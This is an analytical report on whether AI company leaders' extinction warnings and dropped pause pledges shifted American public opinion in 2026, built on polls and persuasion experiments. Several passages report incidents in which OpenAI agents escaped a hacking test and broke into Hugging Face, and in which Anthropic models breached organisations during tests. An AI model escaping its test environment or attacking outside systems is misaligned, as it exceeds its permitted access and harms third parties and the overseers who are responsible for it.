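Changing the content shifted answers by about 50 points, while changing the source shifted them by no more than 2. The margin of error on each source comparison is roughly 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The source made a detectable difference to only one of 14 outcomes, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. With two texts and 14 outcomes, one or two such differences should appear by chance. The text about energy consumption raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI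 companies by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 when it cited the news, but chance could easily explain that gap too.

Before reading anything, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 47 for information from the news media. The most likely reason the source made no difference despite this gap is that the paired texts differed by only a few words and a link. The news articles also reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on much the same authority. But Brodeur and colleagues also cite an experiment on household heating in which Hafner and colleagues varied the messengers' knowledge and trustworthiness and found that only the content of the message mattered.

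The experiment cannot show what happens when a chief executive or a president speaks, because neither source was famous, belonged to a party or had an obvious financial interest in the claim. The subject was also unusually easy to support with figures. Readers can compare a search engine's electricity use with Ireland's, but they have no such figure for the chance that AI kills everyone, so they may have to rely more on the speaker. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to check whether people with more trust in scientists reacted differently, but left this for later work.

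### Whom Americans trust on AI

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% did not have much, and 45% had none. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks the AI industry among the least trusted industries it tracks.

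In the same Quinnipiac survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 47% of adults were both concerned and distrustful. Their worry about extinction evidently does not depend on general confidence in executives. Some may distrust these leaders because they keep building something they call dangerous. A person can doubt that an executive will run his company safely and still believe his warning that the technology is unsafe.

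Executives do better when the question is about companies in general. Axios' *Direct communication from CEOs builds more trust, per new survey* (2025) reports that 22% of 1,084 likely voters named the chief executive as the most trusted source of information in a company crisis, ahead of senior managers and frontline employees. Only 8% wanted to hear from a spokesperson. A chief executive may be a stronger messenger than a spokesperson. However, the survey was not about AI, and people may want to hear from chief executives in a crisis because they have the facts and can act on them.

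People look more to outsiders for guidance on AI safety. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans' trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Party politics would still affect academic speakers somewhat. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, finds that AI itself is not a polarised issue, but that partisans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

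How much people say they trust a source is also an uncertain guide to how much it influences them. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, trust in scientists and trust in the news media differed by 28 points, but there was no clear difference in how much the two persuaded people.

### Who delivers the warning

No published experiment appears to have tested the same warning about extinction from AI with different speakers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to a randomised test. It assigned AI experts to read either a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction or a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But each writer made a different argument, so if Russell's readers became more worried than Joy's, the reason could be what he wrote or his reputation from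 writing a leading textbook.

The same problem affects *AI X-risk in the News*, which measured people's concern before and after they saw media items about AI. Average concern rose by 1.5 points for items from the *Economist* and CNN, but by only 0.9 for a Fox News article and 0.7 for a Fox News video. One suggested explanation is that reputable outlets persuade more. But the items also differed, and in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment content mattered far more than the source.

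Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that summer, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In May, Republicans had given OpenAI a better reputation score than Democrats had, so a good opinion of a company may not extend to its leader's warnings.

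For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. Listeners do not have to take an executive's word for an incident that outsiders can investigate, as they would for a prediction. Such an incident is also hard to dismiss as advertising.

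The comparison is weak evidence, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and also changed other passages. In the August script, for example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The choice of speaker may also affect support for policy less than it affects fear. In the July sessions, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

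## Warnings from AI developers' leaders and their measured effect

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies had been warning the public about their own technology for more than three years. That summer, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had also broken into real organisations' computer systems. Americans who told pollsters in September and October that AI worried them could have been reacting to the warnings, the break-ins or both.

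### A record of warnings and reassurances

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no estimate of the probability of extinction and no proposal for a law, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Later warnings were more specific, and other executives contradicted some of them.

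| Date | Speaker | Message |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook (now Meta) | Talking up doomsday scenarios is "pretty irresponsible" |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of AI researchers and executives | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years |
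| June 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | He disagrees with almost everything Amodei says about AI |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Early September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Resigns, warning that AI could kill everyone |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | The industry must slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*) |
| 15 September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary |

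After Coxon resigned, another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, agreed with him that development needed to be paced, as The Blaze's *Poll* notes. President Trump called the danger a hoax two days later.

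Zuckerberg's reassurance in September was less sweeping than his 2017 one. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A listener could conclude either that companies were already careful enough or that Meta had found something worth worrying about. Anyone who followed the news over these years heard both warnings and reassurances from people with similar jobs and fortunes, so the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate.

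### What experiments on warnings have found

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, ran the first tests of these warnings in 2023, just before the extinction statement made them common. It showed people articles and videos about AI danger, some featuring Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking, and compared their concern before and after. Concern generally rose. But each survey had only about 50 participants, so a share near one half is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The tests cannot show whether Hawking's name contributed to the rise.

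In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more than extinction did.

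Critics of the 2023 statement objected that talk of extinction would distract the public from damage AI was already doing. In these experiments, people worried about both. A parliament has limited time, however, and could still devote it to one danger at the expense of the other, which a survey of individual worries would not detect. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the message but not the speaker, so their experiments support the claim that warnings raise concern but do not show that warnings raise it more when an executive gives them.

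In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

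The rise in the median estimate of existential risk, from 50% to 70%, overstates the effect. People chose among seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change theirs.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
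|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so a high starting point does not by itself explain why the well-informed kept theirs. The pattern looks like pretreatment, since the well-informed had already heard the arguments. If the same holds nationally, each new warning should have less effect on people who follow AI closely, and the people it could still persuade are the least likely to hear it.

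The Harvard figures cannot establish this, though. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of those in the matched sample agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before Soares spoke. There was no control group, and no later survey checked whether changes in people's estimates lasted. People may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an hour of argument from a speaker who was still in the room. The organisers could easily have removed the effect of answering the same question twice by surveying a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only after it, but the results would still have been affected by who chose to come.

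None of these studies shows that a warning changes opinion for long. Battiston and colleagues questioned some of their respondents again and found that the effects of a fictional politician's statements about AI and jobs had vanished after about two months. The effects of a real warning may last longer because news organisations repeat it and friends discuss it, or they may also fade as people stop paying attention.

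### Agreement with the extinction statement

Shortly after the 2023 statement appeared, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed in a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, conducted for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. A survey of Harvard undergraduates the following year found about 40% agreement. The polls sampled different groups, so these differences do not show that opinion changed.

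Nobody knows how much of the majority agreement was due to the statement, because no pollster had put the same sentence to the public before the executives and scientists signed it. "A global priority" is also easy to endorse, since respondents give nothing up by agreeing. The figures do show that the signatories' opinion was not a fringe one. An American who worried about extinction in the summer of 2023 was probably in the majority, whether or not she realised it.

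Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect over the same period. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the largest shift in a series that began in 2021. The public heard the extinction statement in those months, but it was also getting to know ChatGPT, which had been released only weeks before Pew's 2022 survey, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The same difficulty arose in 2026, when the events were more alarming.

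The national level of concern hardly moved from 2023 to June 2026, at 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. Over the same period, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and these changes largely cancelled out. The stable national figure therefore does not rule out an effect from leaders' statements.

Amodei's warning about jobs came between two surveys in which Pew asked whether AI would reduce employment over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. It went from 58% to 75% among Democrats and from 70% to 68% among Republicans. If people had simply accepted Amodei as an expert, the share should have risen in both parties. Perhaps Republicans were already convinced or preferred the president's optimism, and Democrats may have been responding to layoffs in the news or to the industry's closeness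 to Trump. Pew did not ask whether respondents had heard of Amodei.

### Did famous warnings create interest in regulation?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based partly on internet search data, that three years of prominent warnings had produced little public interest in regulating AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement, an open letter calling for a pause and an international summit in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

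Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding reminders of their own death, underestimating exponential growth, and paying less attention to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers therefore advise campaigners to talk about these two themes.

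The search data only weakly support such a broad claim. Tools such as Google Trends usually scale searches against the chart's peak, so one large spike can make earlier steady interest look close to zero. People who hear a warning on the evening news may also see no need to search for it.

By the autumn of 2026, the claim that the public was indifferent no longer described the United States. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, The Straits Times reports. Some probably overstated how closely they follow the news, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with indifference. By early October, AI had become a significant issue in the midterm campaign, and 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most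 US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

Public support for rules is weaker evidence against the claim than public attention is. Trippenbach and colleagues accepted in 2025 that most people favoured strong regulation, but complained that few cared enough to demand it. The 86% who told the September Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, may therefore have been repeating a view they had held for years. To test the claim properly, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would change their vote, write to a senator or give money over AI, and compare the answers with those from before the warnings.

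Job losses remain an easier subject for campaigners than extinction, even with an audience that takes extinction seriously. In the October poll reported by CNA, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. Among Americans in The Pulse of NH's report, 65% saw a high risk of widespread job losses and 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

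### What changed in 2026

By the autumn, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found this in all five surveys he compared, each of which recruited respondents at random. He excluded polls of panels that anyone can join because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked randomly recruited people.

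Only surveys that repeat the same question over time can help show whether the warnings made Americans more negative about AI. Some of the shift came too early for the warnings to have caused it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in a survey Gallup carried out in May 2026, before the break-ins and Amodei's essay.

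| Question | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Roser; Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | CNA |
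| Government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) | CNA |

Reuters described the 39% in September as the highest since it began asking the question in March. The poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. The rise may be real, but it is too uncertain to support an explanation of public opinion.

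The question about humankind's future is more informative, because it mentions the danger Amodei and Coxon were talking about and the October poll included 3,526 registered voters. Roughly the same share had agreed in August 2025, before any of the 2026 warnings. The poll could detect a shift in opinion, since opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose by 8 points over the same period. A large national shift toward believing in the extreme danger therefore looks unlikely.

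Some evidence points the other way. YouGov headlined its report on a poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's use of a panel that people choose to join is no reason to dismiss the trend, because a constant bias cancels out when the same panel answers the same question twice. People who already thought AI could threaten humanity may also have become more frightened. An agree-or-disagree question would miss that change, but one offering "very serious" as an answer could detect it.

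In September, the public wanted a policy similar to the one the executives had requested. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. But 72% of voters had already preferred slower development in the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, so Amodei may have been joining public opinion rather than leading it.

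Norms can change while private opinion stays steady. The September statements could have made people more willing to voice a view they already held, as the news of Trump's victory did in the Pittsburgh experiment. News that 69% of people had followed would be well suited to having this effect. The autumn polls asked people for their own views, so the results are not evidence for or against this explanation.

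### Warnings and break-ins in the same months

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later counted about 700 agents in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September, around the time Coxon resigned.

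A rise in worry between the spring and the autumn could thus come from the break-ins alone. The further 3-point rise after August in the Reuters/Ipsos series could also come from the break-ins rather than the later warnings, even though the August poll was taken after the first disclosures. METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports on the attack only on 26 August, and many people probably first heard of the break-ins in September, when journalists mentioned them to explain why executives were alarmed.

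The incidents also prompted some of the warnings. An engineer who watches agents escape a test has a new reason to speak, and a chief executive has a new reason to call for a slowdown. In that case the statements carried some of the incident's effect to the public, so the effects of the two on public opinion can't be cleanly separated. Most people also knew about the break-ins only because companies and investigators described them. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked another company was itself a public statement, and it was more obviously damaging to OpenAI than a prediction about the next decade would be.

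Polls on which AI dangers people fear give mixed evidence that they learned from the incidents. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH, more than saw a high risk of anything else the report describes. Majorities of every partisan group agreed. The focus groups also support this, since an account of the Hugging Face attack persuaded more people than executives' names did. But hacking is also more probable than extinction, and Americans might have ranked it higher in any year. The September Quinnipiac University Poll found 52% more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% more concerned about agents acting by themselves, which would be surprising if the summer's runaway agents dominated public thinking.

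Americans were also becoming more negative about AI for reasons unrelated to Amodei or the hackers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in a poll published on 16 September, up from about half in 2025. Executives' extinction warnings do not cover water supplies or electricity bills. If dislike of data centres was making people more negative about AI in general, some of them would have given more pessimistic answers about its impact on society even without that summer's events.

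Earlier polls do not provide a clean baseline either. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from early March, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) were among the most worried. If Fox News repeats the question, the results could show whether that concern persisted after the summer's break-ins and the president's claim that it was a hoax, but any change would have several possible causes.

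### How to separate words from events

Researchers can do what history did not, and give people the warning and the incident separately. One random group would read Amodei's warning, a second an account of the Hugging Face attack, a third both and a fourth neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares then wanted developers to slow down:

| | No account of the attack | Account of the attack |
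|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 56% |
| Amodei's warning | 52% | 62% |

In this example, the warning alone raises support by 2 points and the attack alone by 6, but together they raise it by 12, from 50% to 62%. The other 4 points appear only when people experience both, so they can't be credited to either cause alone. Perhaps the attack makes the warning believable, or the warning helps people understand what the attack means. A warning that had little effect in 2023 could therefore have more in 2026, even with the same speaker and wording.

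Researchers would need roughly 20,000 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting a combined effect of this size. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the extra 4 points would be about 6 points. To measure the speaker's effect as well, they would have to add groups who read the same warning attributed to a university scientist or to no one.

The larger obstacle is again pretreatment, because most Americans had already followed the news of the executives' calls by late September. Researchers could focus on people who had not, but they differ from other Americans in how much they care about politics. A better plan is to prepare the survey in advance and run it within hours of the next major warning, before most people have heard about it.

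Daily polling would help measure the effect of real statements. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, Trump replied on the Monday and Zuckerberg spoke on the Tuesday. Interviewing a new random sample every day from the start of September would have let researchers compare Friday's answers with Sunday's, after the essay appeared but before Trump attacked it. The Politico poll began on that Sunday, so it has no answers from before the essay. Daily samples would still capture only quick reactions. To measure lasting effects, researchers would need to interview the same people again weeks later, ask what they now thought other Americans believed, and see whether those who had heard the warning were still more willing to repeat it.

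## How leaders' words and broken pledges weaken norms

Leaders influence norms through their actions as well as their words. When a president disputes an election he might lose, or a chief executive drops a safety pledge, people see a rule broken and learn what happens to the person who broke it. If there are no consequences, the rule may lose force even among people who still agree with it.

### How an unpunished breach leads to others

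This kind of norm erosion starts when someone prominent breaks a rule and the people who could punish the breach (voters, customers, regulators or colleagues) do little about it. Observers then expect a smaller penalty for the next breach. Some people who had obeyed only to avoid the penalty now break the rule too, and if they also go unpunished, observers expect an even smaller penalty.

Suppose an observer expects developers that drop a safety pledge to be punished four times out of five, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen five such cases. She adds each new case to that tally. Suppose also that developers share her expectations, and that their gains from dropping the pledge are spread evenly between zero and the full loss that punishment would cause.

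| Unpunished breaches so far | Expected chance of punishment | Developers that would gain by dropping the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

If the first breach had been punished, the expected chance of punishment would have risen to 83%. An older norm is harder to erode: someone who had seen 50 breaches, 40 of them punished, would lower her estimate only from 80% to 78% after one unpunished case. AI developers began publishing pledges to pause in 2023, so nobody has seen many tests of them.

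No one in this example changes their mind about whether the pledge is a good idea. People in Bursztyn and colleagues' donation experiment likewise became more willing to act in public, with no detectable change in what they did in private. But attitudes may change too. Clayton, Davis and colleagues suggest in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* that people who keep seeing a norm broken may come to see obeying it as optional and less desirable.

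Punishment seems to strengthen a norm most when it comes from the offender's own side. In *Civility norm violations and political accountability*, Cagle and Davis found that respondents supported civility norms more, and wanted violators punished more, when parties held their own officials accountable for breaking them, especially when the offender shared the respondent's party. The federal government is one of the likeliest sources of punishment for AI companies, and Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president gave them reason to expect less of it.

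### Principles, rules and facts

People can keep believing in a general principle, such as "democracy is the best form of government," while excusing someone who breaks a specific rule, such as "a losing candidate should concede." The rule depends on the election having been fair, so a voter who becomes convinced that officials rigged the count may excuse a candidate for refusing to concede. That voter may believe in democracy as firmly as before, and may even think the candidate is defending it.

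The distinction between a principle and a specific rule also applies to AI. Hardly anyone disputes that companies should not endanger the public. Support for the rule that a developer should pause when its safeguards fall behind is easier to weaken, because someone can accept the principle and still believe that a pause would only help a more reckless rival. A survey that covered only the principle could miss a collapse in support for the rule.

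### Experiments with Trump's posts

Clayton and colleagues ran their experiment from 7 to 24 October 2020, in the last weeks of the presidential campaign, when Trump was repeatedly claiming that the election would be fraudulent. They surveyed people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk up to four times, and 2,151 reached the second survey, where the experiment began. In each of the second and third surveys, participants read 20 of Trump's real posts. Ten were harmless and the same for everyone. The researchers randomly varied the other ten, so that a third of participants read attacks on the election, a third read posts that broke other norms, and the rest read ordinary posts about elections or other subjects. To choose the posts, the researchers had a separate group rate how far each of 261 posts departed from past presidents' behavior.

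The attacks on the election barely changed average trust in elections across the whole sample (0.001 standard deviations), but trust moved in opposite directions among Trump's supporters and opponents.

| Effect of reading Trump's attacks on the election | People who approved of Trump | People who disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and confidence in elections | Fell by 0.24 standard deviations | Rose by 0.11 standard deviations |
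| Belief that elections are rigged, on a six-point scale | Rose by 0.24 points | No measurable change |
| Agreement that people should accept election losses peacefully | Fell in the second survey only | No measurable change |
| Belief that a little violence is sometimes needed to count votes correctly | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| General support for political violence | No measurable change | No measurable change |
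| General support for democracy | No measurable change | No measurable change |

About 32% of the sample approved of Trump, so a fall of 0.24 among them and a rise of 0.11 among everyone else cancel out almost exactly.

The largest changes were in beliefs about whether elections are honest. These are beliefs about a fact, and they can undermine the rule that losers accept defeat peacefully without reducing anyone's support for it. Only one survey item measured that support directly, and the change did not last. The belief that elections are rigged rose by 0.43 points in the second survey. The average rise over the last three surveys, including that one, was 0.24 points, so the final two must have averaged about 0.15. The second batch of posts therefore does not seem to have strengthened the effect of the first.

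Posts that broke norms unrelated to elections had a similar but weaker effect on Trump supporters' trust in elections. None of those results remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes at once, so there is little sign that rudeness about journalists, for example, leads to distrust of voting.

Clayton and colleagues also looked for normalization, in which people come to see a broken norm as normal. They asked how accurately the statement that presidential candidates accept narrow defeats describes American politics, and the posts did not change the answers. But someone can know that past candidates conceded and still expect the next one to escape punishment for refusing. The researchers did not measure that expectation, so they did not test the main link in the erosion sequence. They did find some evidence of a different process, in which people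 react less strongly as they see more breaches. Anger and anxiety fell by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale between the second and third surveys, though most of these results also failed the correction.

Hall and Druckman (2023) used a similar design to test several democratic principles separately in *Norm-Violating Rhetoric Undermines Support for Participatory Inclusiveness and Political Equality*. They surveyed 804 people in June and July 2022, half of them Republicans who approved of Trump and half Democrats who did not (Dolan, 2023, *Trump’s norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality*). Each participant read 20 of Trump's real posts. Depending on the participant's group, the posts attacked elections, broke other norms, endorsed candidates in the usual way, or dealt with unrelated matters such as a hurricane.

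Neither kind of norm-breaking post affected how much people preferred democracy to autocracy, but both made Trump's supporters less committed to inclusiveness, as measured by statements such as "Everyone should be allowed to vote". Posts that broke norms unrelated to elections also reduced his supporters' commitment to political equality, such as the idea that government should treat all religions alike. Support for the rule of law rose among his opponents, but the increase was not quite statistically significant. Support also rose among opponents who read ordinary endorsements, so they may have been reacting to Trump himself rather than to the norm-breaking.

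In both experiments, general support for democracy held steady while support for something narrower fell among the leader's followers. Hall and Druckman's result is less certain. With about 100 Trump supporters in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, well above the 0.24 that Clayton and colleagues found for trust. Hall and Druckman also compared three groups with the baseline on five outcomes, separately for supporters and opponents. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, one or two of those 30 comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

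Attacks on a norm or an institution can also strengthen it. *Donald Trump’s tweets attacking the media, Congress, and the courts often backfired* (Dolan, 2022) reports research in which Trump's attacks often increased support for the institutions he attacked. The 2020 rise in his opponents' trust in elections fits this pattern. Whether an attack weakens or strengthens a norm overall may therefore depend on how many people admire the attacker.

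### A year of surveys

If leaders' attacks steadily eroded democratic norms, surveys repeated over a long period should show the decline. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of 1,000 Americans that the polling company YouGov ran every week from September 2022 to October 2023. The surveys had 45,095 respondents after excluding people who failed an attention check, and 5,231 people were interviewed twice.

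Large majorities in both parties opposed every breach of democratic norms they were asked about. Support for these breaches ranged from 8.4% for closing polling stations in areas that support the other party to 18.5% for letting the government censor media that mostly attack the respondent's party. Support for murdering a political opponent was 1.7%. Holliday and colleagues call this opposition remarkably stable. Support for breaking the norms rose by only 0.02 to 0.07 percentage points a week, and by even less among people they interviewed more than once.

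Over 55 weeks, however, those weekly figures add up to between 1 and 4 points, which is a lot for opinions that fewer than one in five people hold. Support for one view rose steadily among Republicans, with about 20% agreeing that when their party's candidate disputes an election, others in the party should be more loyal to the party than to election rules and the Constitution.

Holliday and colleagues compared people whose representative in Congress had voted to overturn the 2020 result with people whose representative had not. Both groups were about equally likely to put party above the Constitution, and the data rule out a rate more than about 1 point higher among people whose representative had voted to overturn the result. In January 2021, 66% of House Republicans who voted on the result backed objections to it, so the politicians were far more willing to break the norm than their voters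 were.

This comparison would miss a national leader's influence, because Republicans in every district heard Trump say the election was stolen, whether or not their own representative repeated it. Many voters also know little about their representative. The comparison does show that a local politician's denial added no detectable support for breaking the rules.

### How both results can be right

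The experiments and the surveys mostly measured different things. Clayton and colleagues found the clearest damage in supporters' belief that elections are honest, while Holliday and colleagues asked whether people approve of breaking rules. A voter can think the last election was dishonest and still oppose closing polling stations. Holliday and colleagues also cite national figures suggesting that belief in honest elections fell and stayed low. The share of Republicans with faith in election outcomes was 77% in 2018, 40% in 2020 and 44% in 2022.

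The surveys also began almost two years after the 2020 election, so any earlier erosion would already be in the first week's answers. Constant rhetoric can also leave survey results flat. Suppose a leader's posts add 2 points each week to the share of people who tolerate a breach, and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next week. The total rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 points and soon settles near 4. A survey that started in the tenth week would show no trend, though tolerance would be 4 points higher than if the leader had not posted. An experiment that showed people one extra week's posts would show a 2-point effect that soon disappeared.

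Attitudes to norms may also depend on who is in power. *It's Not Just Trump* draws on surveys from 2006 to 2021 and finds that both Democrats and Republicans tolerate more breaches when their own party holds the presidency. Holliday and colleagues collected their data under a Democratic president, when Republicans had less to gain from a president who ignored the rules.

Longer-term studies of prejudice have mixed results on private attitudes. *Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* (2022) combines 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants, and finds that explicit racial and religious prejudice increased among Trump's supporters after his political rise. According to *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026), people thought prejudice against the groups Trump had targeted was more acceptable after the 2016 election, yet both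 his voters and Clinton's reported being less prejudiced themselves. Perhaps they felt less prejudiced because they compared themselves with a public standard that had become more tolerant of prejudice. PsyPost's *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* describes a similar shift in acceptability after his second victory.

Survey respondents also overestimated the other party's support for breaking norms, in some cases by four or five times. Someone who believes his opponents are about to abandon a rule has a reason to abandon it first, even if few people on either side want to. Holliday and colleagues also point out that Americans keep electing politicians who break norms the voters themselves support. In the erosion sequence, disapproval protects a norm only if it has consequences for the offender.

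### AI companies' pledges to pause

The public could see a breach of this kind in 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that earlier versions set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing if it could not meet them. The third version, announced on 24 February, no longer contained that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

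The company told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. If the most cautious developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when competition is fierce, so a pledge that lapses under competition gives little protection when people most need it. The dispute is largely about whether one company's pause would persuade other companies or governments to follow, or would only change which company is ahead.

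The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still commits the company to published risk reports, external review and a roadmap for safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the earlier policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with influencing laws in California and New York. But he complains that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers to releasing a model with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

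A company that withdraws a pledge before it requires anything has not technically broken it, but observers may still conclude that the company keeps such promises only until doing so becomes difficult. They may then give less weight to its later promises, even those it intends to keep.

By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute adds that leading companies were doing this while publicly calling for a pause.

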